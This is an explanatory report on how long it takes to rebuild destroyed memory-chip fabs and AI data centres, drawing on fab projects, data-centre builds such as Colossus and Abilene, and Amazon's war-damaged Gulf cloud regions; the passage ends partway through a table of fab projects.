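# How long it takes to rebuild destroyed memory-chip factories and data centres

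## Memory chips, the plants that make them, and what counts as restored

Artificial intelligence runs on computers in data centres, and those computers need memory chips from a small number of factories. War, fire or earthquake can destroy either kind of building. The replacement times often given are about ten years for a memory line and months for a data hall. A memory line is the set of machines and process recipes that makes one family of memory chips. A data hall is a room or building that holds powered and cooled racks of computers.

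People who use these figures seldom say what events they measure from and to. The ten-year figure resembles the history of CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, which is a poor guide to rebuilding. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) dates the company's founding to 2016 and its first annual profit to 2025. CXMT began without its own manufacturing process, whereas an established maker that loses a plant still has its process and probably most of its engineers. Profit also depends on prices, so it can come well after production starts. CXMT already had about $1.2 billion of revenue in 2023, at a gross margin of minus 113 percent. The think tank CEPA says that new memory capacity in general takes at least two years.

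Build times for data halls, the rooms that hold the servers, can also be misleading. Amazon's cloud business has a scheme called Project Houdini, which prefabricates the fit-out of these rooms. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, it cuts the wait before servers are installed from months to weeks. That excludes the time needed to construct the outer building, connect it to the grid and deliver the servers.

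### What the chips do

DRAM is a computer's fast working memory. Each cell holds one bit as a small electric charge in a capacitor, and a transistor controls access to it. The charge leaks away, so DRAM loses its contents without power. NAND flash, the memory in solid-state drives, keeps its contents when the power goes off, but it is slower and is used for storage.

The DRAM cell has a simple design but is very hard to make. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) reports that the capacitors are almost a hundred times as tall as they are wide, and that each stores only tens of thousands of electrons. Reading a bit requires distinguishing that small charge from electrical noise, and slight variations in manufacturing or temperature can cause errors. These difficulties have slowed progress. DRAM density has roughly doubled over the past decade, compared with a hundredfold gain per decade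 when it was growing fastest.

AI accelerators, the processors built for AI work, need unusually large amounts of data at high speed. Processor speeds have risen much faster than the rate at which memory can supply data, a mismatch that the University of Navarra's *The 'Ramaggedon'* calls the "memory wall". Manufacturers address this with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips wired together vertically and placed beside the processor in the same package. A factory that has finished processors but no HBM cannot complete accelerators designed to use it.

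HBM begins as DRAM wafers, so the two products compete for the same capacity. A maker can move some of that capacity between them, which gives it a little flexibility after an accident. Losing a DRAM line may therefore reduce the world's HBM supply even if that line never made HBM.

### From blank wafer to memory chip

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Its central hall is the cleanroom, where filters and airflow keep dust off the wafers. The building also keeps the cleanroom's temperature, humidity and vibration within narrow limits. Each machine inside, called a tool, performs or checks one kind of manufacturing step.

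*RAMageddon*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes the basic cycle of chipmaking. A tool coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography tool then shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and a developer washes away part of the coating. Charged gas etches the exposed material into trenches and connections. Other tools fire boron or phosphorus ions into the silicon to change its conductivity, then heat the wafer briefly to repair the damage to the crystal. Deposition tools add new layers between these steps, and the fab repeats the cycle with different masks until the circuit is complete.

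Modern DRAM can take more than 1,000 steps over 12 to 16 weeks to make, according to Valyu, and AIChE also gives three to four months in the fab. Longer estimates usually cover more of the supply chain. *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives four to six months and more than 500 stages for chips in general, but includes design and final testing.

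The length of the production cycle sets a minimum time for any recovery. Even a fab with every tool working and staff who know the recipe well would ship nothing in its first three months. If engineers change a step and the effect shows only in the finished chip, they wait about as long to learn whether the change worked. That delay slows efforts to raise yield, the share of chips that work.

Memory makers also replace their processes every few years. They label recent DRAM process generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, each with smaller cells than the last. Patel and colleagues calculate that, at equal yield, a wafer of Samsung's 1c DRAM carries about 70 percent more bits than a wafer of its 1a DRAM. A rebuilt 1c line could therefore produce as many bits from about 59,000 wafers as a 1a line did from 100,000, so counting wafers alone would understate the recovery.

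### Who makes memory, and where

Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate DRAM. CXMT has become a distant fourth by revenue. The latest DRAM shares below come from the market tracker Counterpoint Research, as reported in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). The HBM shares are one quarter older and come from Counterpoint's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Wang and colleagues supply the capacity estimates.

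| Company | DRAM revenue, third quarter 2026 | HBM revenue, second quarter 2026 | DRAM wafers a month, end of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Samsung | 38% | 33% | 720,000 |
| SK Hynix | 29% | 50% | 595,000 |
| Micron | 21% | 18% | 385,000 |
| CXMT | 9% | not listed | 350,000 |

TrendForce, another tracker, gives almost the same third-quarter shares for the three leaders. UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* reports its figures as 37.8, 28.7 and 20.6 percent of a market worth more than $192.6 billion.

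Revenue is a weak measure of what a disaster would remove. SK Hynix's share of DRAM revenue fell from 39 percent to 25 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, then rose to 29 percent the next quarter, though it lost no major fab in either period. CXMT earns 9 percent of DRAM revenue but has about 17 percent of the four companies' combined wafer capacity, because its wafers carry older and cheaper products and hardly any HBM. The process generation and the product matter more than the company's rank when estimating lost AI capacity.

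A company's nationality is also a poor guide to where its fabs are. The OECD's *The chip landscape* measures DRAM and NAND capacity by fab location, in 8-inch wafer equivalents. In September 2025, South Korea had capacity for 4.58 million wafers a month, China 2.37 million and Japan 2.21 million. The OECD warns that its data on chip types are incomplete, so these figures are rough, but South Korea's capacity is nearly twice China's.

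That concentration worries governments and buyers for several reasons, including the threat from North Korea and the supply of energy. *Memory chip production at risk as North Korea ramps up threats* (Tom's Hardware) reports that in January 2024 the North's leader, Kim Jong Un, called for a constitution that would define the South as the North's principal enemy, though he also said the North would not start a war unilaterally. The planned chip complex at Yongin would need 16 gigawatts, about 17 percent of South Korea's peak demand, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the country as dependent on energy from abroad.

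Taiwan has memory fabs, including Micron's, but it is more important for advanced logic chips, which include the processors in AI accelerators. The OECD ranks Taiwan first in that category, with 1.55 million wafers a month compared with 0.84 million in the United States. China claims Taiwan, and a war over the island could stop the supply of accelerators even if every Korean memory fab kept running.

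Other fabs could not easily fill the gap. Of the 79 fabs in the OECD's data that can make DRAM or NAND, more than 88 percent make no other type of chip, and fabs built for logic lack the tools and recipes for memory. Memory makers also have no idle lines. Wang and colleagues assume that plants run at more than 95 percent of capacity and still expect DRAM supply in 2026 to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage. Prices also point to a shortage. Samsung said its memory prices rose 90 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

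### Five finish lines

A report that a fab is "back" can refer to any of five events:

1. Building ready. The cleanroom meets its limits for air, temperature and vibration, and power, water and gases reach the places where tools will stand.
2. Tools installed. Suppliers and fab staff have connected and tested the machines for the planned first stage of production.
3. First wafer. One wafer has gone through the complete process. Many of its chips, or all of them, may be faulty.
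4. Qualified product. A customer has tested the chips and approved them for purchase in volume, a procedure known as qualification.
5. Full output at normal yield. The line processes its planned number of wafers each month, and the usual share of the chips work.

Micron's new fab in Boise, Idaho, shows how much the choice of endpoint matters. TrendForce (2025), relaying a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times, wrote in October 2025 that the first phase of the fab was complete and that mass production would begin in 2027. Taking October 2025 as the completion date, mass production would begin 14 to 26 months after the building was finished. Full output comes later still, after the ramp, when a new line raises its output and yield to the planned level.

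The interval between completion and production varies a good deal from one project to another. SK Hynix expected to complete its M15X fab in South Korea early in the fourth quarter of 2025, and the industry table *Fab Tracker Q226* lists production there as moved up to the first half of 2026. That would put the gap at less than nine months. "Complete" may cover more finished work at M15X than at Boise, so it helps to check what each completion date covers before comparing them.

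Qualification can delay volume sales of a new chip even when a company's fabs are undamaged. In June 2026 TrendForce said that SK Hynix, the market leader, had run into trouble with the timing of data signals in HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, which delayed customer approval. Volume production slipped to the third quarter, and SK Hynix moved some of the capacity to ordinary DRAM. Kwon (2026) reports this in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, along with an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. Bernstein worked from export statistics, so the ranking is tentative.

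For questions about AI, the earliest useful point to count a plant as restored is usually when it produces qualified HBM, because accelerator makers cannot use unapproved memory. Full output is the better test for questions about prices or a country's supply.

### Four kinds of loss

The starting point needs the same care, since "a destroyed memory line" can mean losses of very different size.

The smallest loss is a single production line whose owner has others like it. Micron's planned addition at Hiroshima in Japan, 25,000 wafers a month, equals a little over 1 percent of the four leading companies' combined DRAM capacity. The OECD gives 150,000 to 200,000 12-inch wafers a month for several planned memory fabs, and a DRAM fab of that size would have 7 to 10 percent of the combined capacity. In the 2026 market, losing a fab that large would roughly double the shortage. The owner could nevertheless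 copy working recipes from a similar line and send experienced staff to the new one.

A company may instead lose an entire site, with several fabs and the power, water and gas systems they share. It then matters whether the company has another site running the same process and what has happened to its engineers. CXMT's history gives some idea of the engineers' value. CXMT said it had obtained about 2.8 terabytes of technical documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and it later licensed many of Qimonda's patents. It also hired a Qimonda veteran, Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who, according to Wang and colleagues, brought the judgement about integration and yield that the documents lacked. A firm that kept its files but lost its engineers would be worse off than a list of destroyed machines suggests.

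A country that lost most of its capacity would also lose much of the outside help. If the country were South Korea, Samsung and SK Hynix would be ordering tools from the same suppliers at the same time, and surviving plants elsewhere would already be full. New fabs planned in other countries would cover only part of the gap. The OECD lists 1.71 million wafers a month of planned or unfinished memory capacity in the United States and 0.38 million in China. Together these equal about 46 percent of South Korea's current capacity, and they include NAND as well as DRAM. The largest planned expansion, 2.36 million wafers a month, is in South Korea.

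Finally, the owner of a line may be unable to buy foreign tools. This depends more on law and politics than on the extent of the damage, and it can affect a single line or a whole country. Chinese fabs are the main case. CSIS found, from data mostly for 2021, that more than half of their wafer-processing equipment came from the United States and that China made less than 2 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, the lithography tools that use extreme ultraviolet light. Even a surviving tool needs spare parts, software updates and help from its supplier. Korean owners can face the same obstacle in China, where SK Hynix relies on export licences, the government permissions needed to sell or service controlled equipment abroad. *Fab Tracker Q226* lists SK Hynix's licence as granted for 2026 and likely for 2027. Modest damage at a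 Chinese site could therefore take longer to repair than much greater damage in South Korea, and an owner without the necessary tools might have to rebuild with an older process generation.

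## Rebuilding a data centre

A data centre is simpler to replace than a memory line because its owner buys almost everything in it ready to use. The servers arrive working, so the owner doesn't have to raise yields or wait three months for the first product. Most of the time goes into the building, its cooling and above all its electricity supply. The data centre can be running again in months if these survive, but may take years if they have been lost.

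### From cleared site to working servers

Builders usually clear the site, lay foundations, put up the steel frame, roof and walls, install cooling and electrical equipment, fill the racks with servers, and test everything together. Many of these steps overlap, so the total time is shorter than the sum of their durations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the normal time for most data centres at 18 to 30 months, from concept to commissioning (the final testing before use).

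Clearing a large plot takes a few months. At a site in Milam County, Texas, intended for OpenAI, land clearing began in late September 2025 and was mostly finished by early January, when the first sections of foundation appeared. These dates come from *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements. A burnt or bombed site is smaller but harder to clear, because crews have to remove wreckage and cannot begin until the authorities let them in.

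Getting electricity often takes longest. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, cites an industry estimate that new US data centres wait four years on average for power, while building the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most markets. Waits vary widely by location. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that waits in Northern Virginia rose from two years to as many as seven, and that Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests.

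Those queues are for new connections. An owner who rebuilds on the same plot may still have the old connection, and the wait for power then depends largely on whether the substation survived. Substations contain transformers, which lower the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and in recent years buyers have commonly waited two years or more for them. Building the substation takes additional time. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) describes a one-gigawatt substation at the campus that the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. The substation was incomplete in September 2025, close to completion in January 2026 and apparently finished in July.

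Some developers avoid the queue by generating their own power. At least three of the seven US sites in OpenAI's Stargate programme will use on-site gas plants, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). This only helps if developers can get turbines. Cleanview puts the wait between order and delivery at up to seven years for combined-cycle turbines, the efficient kind that most gas power stations use. In December 2024, Crusoe instead ordered ten smaller turbines derived from jet engines. The power plant at Abilene looked complete to Epoch AI about 15 months later, in March 2026.

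Permits for on-site power plants can take days or years. Texas approved Crusoe's first one in six days. In New Jersey, a data centre for Microsoft has repeatedly failed to get an air permit for its engines, and the alternative permit would take years. Generating power on site is also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive gave a cost of $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. Cleanview's usual range for an empty building with power is $9 billion to $11 billion.

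Builders publish much less about fibre. Epoch AI counts network integration as part of the interior fit-out, so its records don't give a separate time for it. A damaged site also needs its outside cables restored, and Amazon listed both connectivity and power among the things it had to restore in Bahrain.

The shell can go up faster than the American norm if the developer pays for enough labour. Crusoe began vertical construction of its first two buildings at Abilene in September 2024, with thousands of people working around the clock, and announced twelve months later that they were running. Khazna's 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, has gone more slowly. Khazna broke ground in October 2024 and promised completion within 15 months. Satellite images that the Federation of American Scientists examined show unfinished foundations in April 2025, a steel frame nearing completion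 in August and progress on the roof in November. In April 2025, long before the war in the Gulf, Khazna announced that the first phase would be completed in December 2026, about 26 months after it broke ground.

Epoch AI assumes that the interior, racks and network take 150 days once the roof is on, and longer if cooling or power equipment arrives late. Abilene's fourth building took about eight months. Its roof was complete in September 2025, about 80 percent of its chillers were in place in January, and Epoch AI estimates that it began operating in May. Amazon's prefabricated fit-outs could shorten this stage.

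Filling the racks is quick if the servers are already there. NVIDIA (2024) reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began training a model at its Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, 19 days after the first rack arrived. At Abilene, about three months passed between the first deliveries and full operation of the first building, which has about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors according to Epoch AI. Buying the processors takes longer than installing them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a lead time of about half a year for orders worth between $30 million and $1 billion.

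Testing does not catch every fault. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. A site can therefore be described as operational for months before customers can depend on it.

### Colossus and the gigawatt sites

The best-known record is for Colossus. Nvidia, which supplied the processors, said that it and xAI had built the facility and the computer in 122 days, but gave no start or finish date. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives a similar figure of 131 days, from the first visible work on 24 April 2024 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors on 2 September.

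But xAI converted a former Electrolux factory, so the 122 days cover only the fit-out and the installation of computers, not the construction of a shell or a permanent power supply. The local utility's nearby substation could provide 8 megawatts, while the computers alone needed 139 megawatts by September. xAI made up the difference with gas turbines, and by April 2025 aerial photographs showed 35 of them. The Federation of American Scientists calls that a clear violation of the company's permits, which covered 15. The utility did not expect to supply the full 300 megawatts that xAI had requested until autumn 2025, about a year and a half after work began.

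For its next site, Colossus 2, xAI also started with an existing building and cleared the land beside it. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* repeats an estimate by SemiAnalysis that the site took six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with around 15 months for sites built by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives a figure of nearly eight months for Colossus 2. The two estimates seem to use different endpoints. After six months the site had enough chillers for 200 megawatts, but the gas turbines were not yet fully connected.

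Those turbines stand just across the state line in Mississippi. Civil-rights and environmental groups sued xAI in April 2026, alleging that it ran them without permits. State regulators confirmed 46 temporary units, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. xAI responded that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them. An owner rebuilding after a disaster could copy this method only where regulators would tolerate it, though governments sometimes relax permit rules in an emergency.

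The table compares these two sites with two built on bare land. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) is the source of the figures for Amazon's campus in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic. The megawatt figures cover only computing equipment, and the times run from the first visible work on each site.

| Site | Existing building? | Start | First large block running | Close to a gigawatt |
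|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Yes | April 2024 | 139 MW after 4 months | Not planned |
| Colossus 2 | Yes, with new buildings added | February 2025 | 239 MW after 8 months | 946 MW after 15 months |
| New Carlisle | No | February 2024 | 398 MW after 16 months | 910 MW after 25 months |
| Abilene | No | May 2024 | 103 MW after 16 months | 824 MW after 29 months |

Starting from bare land, both builders took about 16 months to get the first computers running. Cleanview's figure of 12 months for Abilene is measured from the start of vertical construction, about four months after the land clearing. None of these figures includes the time spent finding the site, designing it or ordering the equipment. Abilene also started with a 200-megawatt substation, which had been there since 2022.

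Some of the finish dates are inferences. Epoch AI inferred that the first seven buildings at New Carlisle were finished in June 2025 because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. That date is broadly consistent with a statement in October by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 chips were running there. The November 2026 date for the last two buildings at Abilene is also an estimate.

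Epoch AI's median so far for whole sites is two to two and a half years from land clearing to one gigawatt. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years, but the low end was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. It also forecast when three of the sites would reach a gigawatt of total power, including cooling: New Carlisle in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Cleanview's satellite analysis indicates that New Carlisle passed a gigawatt in March. Epoch AI's later records suggest that Colossus 2 did so between April and June, and Abilene around November. So all three were roughly two to four months late, even though construction was well advanced when Epoch AI made the forecasts.

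Delays of that size are common. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that satellite data from the firm SynMax suggest delays of more than three months at major US projects, partly because of shortages of labour, materials and utility connections. The companies deny being behind schedule. A rebuild estimate based on a developer's announced date should probably include a few extra months.

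### What happened to Amazon's Gulf sites

All of these builders worked in peacetime. The 2026 war in the Gulf produced the first long record of a large cloud company trying to recover from military attack. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded with missile and drone attacks on Israel and the Gulf states. Iran's targets included data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

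AWS groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into availability zones of one or more data centres. If a fire or power cut disables one zone, customers can continue in another. The strikes at the start of March badly impaired two of the UAE region's three zones, and a drone that landed close to a building in Bahrain damaged one zone there. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the standard recovery plans failed because AWS lost two zones at once, and customers were responsible for their own remote backups.

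Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces Amazon's status-page notices from those days. On the morning of 2 March, Amazon expected recovery in Bahrain to take "many hours". By the afternoon it expected "at least a day", because it had to repair the building, cooling and power, coordinate with local authorities and keep its staff safe. That night it confirmed the drone strikes and described structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. It warned of a prolonged recovery and advised customers to consider moving out of the region.

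Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* cites a Business Insider report on a leaked Amazon document about the damage in the UAE. According to the document, one building took a direct hit that put 14 racks of servers out of action and affected five more. Water got in and the cooling failed. A second building had an indirect hit and a smaller fire. Nineteen racks is a small loss for a cloud data centre, which suggests that the building and its services were at first a bigger obstacle than the servers. The count may leave out equipment that water or heat ruined later.

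W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported a disruption in Bahrain from drone activity on 24 March, the second that month. In April the region lost a second zone and went completely offline. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as "resolved" on 21 April, after 50 days, but that label does not show whether the service was working. On 30 April Amazon told customers of both regions to restore their systems elsewhere from remote backups. It suspended billing and said repairs would take "several months", as Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’* reports.

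The next major notice came on 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes. Amazon said it could not restore access to anything hosted only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. It promised updates on the UAE, where it was replacing infrastructure, "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027, but gave no reopening date for either. A Wall Street Journal article from around that time, carried by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, reported more than 130 services still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain, with only five restored in each.

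Nothing suggests that there has been a restart since then. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), published on 26 October, still gives the September notice as Amazon's position. Three days later, The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026) described Amazon as struggling to repair the sites.

### Data, customers and buildings

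News reports often run three different outcomes together when they say that Amazon "cannot restore" its Gulf sites.

Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* reports that some data is permanently lost. In the UAE, this includes everything that customers kept only in mec1-az2, one of the two zones that drones hit directly. Amazon was still trying to recover resources in the UAE's other two zones. In Bahrain, everything that existed only in that region is lost. A new building would not restore any of this data, so the September announcement is weak evidence about construction times.

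Most customers recovered long before the buildings were repaired. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced full service the next day, according to Centrum.cz. According to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, Amazon said that most Bahrain customers had moved before the region went offline, and it helped others start again from backups. The UAE's generally strict rules about where domestic companies keep their data slowed some customers, but the country allowed some organisations to send theirs abroad while repairs continued.

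Such moves depend on spare capacity elsewhere. A bank's records and applications take up a small part of a global cloud. Replacing a gigawatt of AI accelerators would take much more capacity, and AI data centres tend to be far bigger than the cloud sites Iran hit, according to the Wall Street Journal. Careem's recovery is therefore a poor guide to what would follow the loss of an AI campus.

Amazon has given few details about the physical rebuilding. It describes the work in the UAE as "replacing the affected infrastructure", which sounds like new equipment and perhaps new buildings. For Bahrain, it has promised only to support customers "in the long term". It has not said which buildings it will repair, whether it has ordered equipment or when it expects to finish.

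### How much of the delay comes from the war

Continuing danger is the obvious explanation, and good evidence supports part of it. Amazon was still repairing the first damage in Bahrain when the region lost its second zone. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz has delayed supplies for some Gulf data centres, and insurance costs have risen sharply. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 possible corporate targets in March, and in October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened to punish governments and firms that help AI companies Iran accuses of aiding attacks.

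Yet other companies have kept building in the same countries. An Oracle executive told The National that the company had added "a couple" of data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia over six months of war and its aftermath, and planned more. Oracle keeps their locations secret for fear of attack. Microsoft has a 200-megawatt site under construction in Abu Dhabi. Amazon said in August that it would still open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. EnterpriseAM's analysts saw no broad stoppage across more than $100 billion of Gulf projects, though the UAE is considering a more dispersed layout for its largest AI campus.

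These examples show that construction is still possible despite the danger, but they are less useful for estimating how fast Amazon could have rebuilt. Oracle did not say whether it had put up new buildings or installed servers in existing ones, and some of the other projects began before the war. Amazon may also face a higher risk at sites that Iran has already hit. The Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the company because it supported the US military.

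Ordinary construction time also explains much of the delay. Khazna's peacetime schedule for the first phase at Ajman was 26 months. If Amazon has to replace a whole building in the UAE, nobody should have expected it to finish by September 2026, or even by December. Money is unlikely to be the constraint, since *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) puts the company's planned capital spending for the year at $220 billion. A lack of urgency may be, because Amazon had less reason to hurry back to a dangerous site once most customers had settled in other regions.

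The war therefore accounts for more of the delay in Bahrain, where a further disruption took the whole region offline, than in the UAE. The delay in the third UAE zone is the hardest to explain by construction time, because no drone hit it. At the start of March the zone was working normally, apart from services that relied on the other two zones, but in September Amazon was still recovering resources there and in infrastructure that the whole region shares. The reason could be wartime danger, the way cloud services depend on one another, or both, but Amazon has not published enough to tell.

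### Two fires in peacetime

Two accidents give some idea of how recovery goes without the danger. In March 2021 a fire destroyed one of four data centres that the French cloud company OVH ran on a single campus in Strasbourg, and burnt part of a second. The other two survived but lost power. OVH restarted them within weeks and gave customers replacement servers at its other sites, which was easier because it assembles its own servers. It never brought the destroyed building back into service. Some customers had kept their backups on the same campus and lost both their data and the backups.

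In September 2025 a battery fire burnt one server room at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. The centre's shutdown took about 700 government systems offline. Most were running again by early November. Engineers restarted equipment in the undamaged rooms and moved some of the systems from the burnt room to another government centre in Daegu. An online drive where civil servants stored their work had no outside backup, and its 858 terabytes of files were lost.

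The permanent loss of data in the Gulf was therefore not unique to war, but the surviving equipment took longer to come back there than in Strasbourg and Daejeon. At those two sites, engineers could enter once the fire was out, repair the power and cooling, and restart the undamaged rooms in weeks. In the UAE, Amazon was still working after six months on a zone that no drone had struck. This is the best evidence that the war slowed the recovery, although AWS regions are larger and more interdependent than either of the other sites.

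After their fires, OVH and the South Korean government restored service in weeks, mainly by using buildings they already had. They spent that time restarting surviving equipment and moving to spare rooms, so their recovery times are a poor basis for estimating how long it takes to replace a destroyed data hall.

### When "months" is the right figure

The figure fits best when the building's shell and power supply survive. Colossus 1 went from an empty factory to 100,000 processors in a little over four months, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is five months from finished roof to operation. Buying the processors takes half a year, but the fit-out can go on in the meantime, so an owner in this position might reasonably plan on six to nine months.

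If the building is destroyed but the grid connection and substation survive, rebuilding in 12 to 16 months would be a good result by the standards of Abilene and New Carlisle. Many American builders would need 18 to 24 months for the shell alone. If the substation is also lost, waiting for transformers could add more time than the construction itself takes. If the owner has to queue for a new grid connection, the total could reach four years or more, unless the owner can get gas turbines and permission to run them. A whole gigawatt campus takes two years or longer even when work goes fairly well.

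All of these estimates assume that crews can work without being attacked. Another strike can undo months of repairs, as happened in Bahrain, and the threat of one may lead an owner to rebuild in another country.

They also assume that the servers can be bought. IT hardware accounts for about $30 billion of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates for a typical gigawatt of server power, so most of the cost of replacing a destroyed campus is buying new computers. In some countries the purchase also needs foreign approval, and the UAE spent years persuading Washington to let it buy the best American AI chips. If the same war had destroyed the fabs that make HBM, a finished data hall with power and cooling could stand empty until memory production recovered.

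## Putting up a new memory fab, from cleared site to first wafer

A fab is built much like a data centre, but takes longer because the building also has to supply clean air, water, gases and power to thousands of machines within narrow limits. Recent Korean memory fabs need about two to three years from ground-breaking to first output, if current plans hold. Micron's new fabs in the United States need closer to four or five years.

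### What the building has to provide

Lithography tools print patterns much smaller than a speck of dust, and slight shaking can blur them. Builders therefore lay very heavy foundations and usually separate the cleanroom floor from the rest of the structure, so that pumps, fans and traffic don't disturb the tools. Each of Micron's two new fabs in Boise will take 70,000 tons of steel and 300,000 cubic yards of concrete, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. Fans constantly recirculate the cleanroom air, pushing it down through filters in the ceiling and out through the floor, across 600,000 square feet in each fab.

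A fab needs its own plant to make ultrapure water, which tools use to rinse the wafers between steps. The plant removes almost all salts, particles and organic matter. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that a modern fab uses five million gallons of water a day. Many of the gases used in a fab are toxic or catch fire in air, so they need sealed pipework and leak detectors. Gas suppliers often build plants and warehouses nearby. The waste plant must also work before production starts, because the fab has to treat its acids, solvents and exhaust gases.

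Data halls also need a lot of power, but a fab copes less well with an interruption because it holds months of half-finished wafers. When the Texas grid failed in February 2021, chip factories belonging to Samsung, NXP and Infineon shut for several weeks, and Samsung alone lost more than $270 million.

All these services have to reach the individual tools. Semiconductor Digest describes a large fab with 2,000 tools and an average of 50 connections per tool, or about 100,000 connections in total. By comparison, a rack of servers needs little more than power, cooling and network cables.

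VerWey puts the building's shell at 20 to 40 percent of the capital cost of a new fab, and most of the rest goes on tools.

### The order of work

SK Hynix's first fab at Yongin, Y1, is a useful example because its first section is nearly finished. *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (이, 2026), an article in the Korean newspaper ETNews, reports that in early November 2026 the frame was complete, the wastewater plant and underground water tanks were more than 99 percent finished and under test, and the central utility building was about 90 percent finished. But reporters who toured the third floor that month saw bare polished concrete, with no pipes or equipment in the area they visited, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Inside SK hynix’s $655 million chip test bed*.

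SK Hynix plans to open the first cleanroom in February 2027. Crews will then move in the tools, connect them to power and gas, adjust them and run trial wafers. The company expects the first production wafers in the fourth quarter of 2027, eight to ten months after the cleanroom opens.

Some of this work has to happen in sequence. Nobody can fit out a cleanroom before the frame and roof are up, and tools can't go in while construction is still raising dust. These steps form the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that sets the earliest possible finish. Much of the remaining work can overlap with it:

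- Water, waste and power plants can go up beside the main building, as they did at Yongin.
- Companies order tools long before they have anywhere to put them. Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab*, reported orders for Y1 in July 2026, seven months before the cleanroom was due to open. In the same month Samsung was choosing tool suppliers for its P5 fab at Pyeongtaek while the frame was still rising, according to *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박* (권, 2026).
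- One part of a fab can run while crews build the next. Y1 will have six cleanrooms. Work on the second section began in April 2026 and should finish in June 2028, well after the first is due to start production.

Samsung is trying to overlap the stages even more at P5. 東方財富網's *抢抓AI存储需求！三星加快建设P5晶圆厂 设备进厂提前至明年Q2* (2026) reports that Samsung has offered to accept tools in early 2027 and store them elsewhere until the cleanroom is ready. Samsung is worried about delivery times, and late tools can hold up a fab whose building is finished.

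A fab built in phases starts production with a small part of its planned capacity. The first tools ordered for Y1 will support about 20,000 wafers a month. SemiWiki (2026), reposting a Korea JoongAng Daily article, gives 300,000 a month for the whole fab once all six cleanrooms are running. First output would therefore come from about 7 percent of the planned capacity, and engineers would still have to raise the yield.

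### Five recent projects

The table gives the main dates for five new memory fabs. The cleanroom column shows when tools could first go in, except for Boise, where it shows when Micron reportedly completed the first phase of the building.

| Fab | Announced | Ground broken | Cleanroom | First output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | September 2022, again in April 2024 | April 2024 | October 2025 | January–February 2026 |
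| SK Hynix Y1, Yongin | July 2024 (funding) | February 2025 | February 2027 (plan) | Fourth quarter 2027 (plan) |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | November 2025 (restart) | January 2026 (restart) | May–June 2027 (plan) | Late 2028 (plan) |
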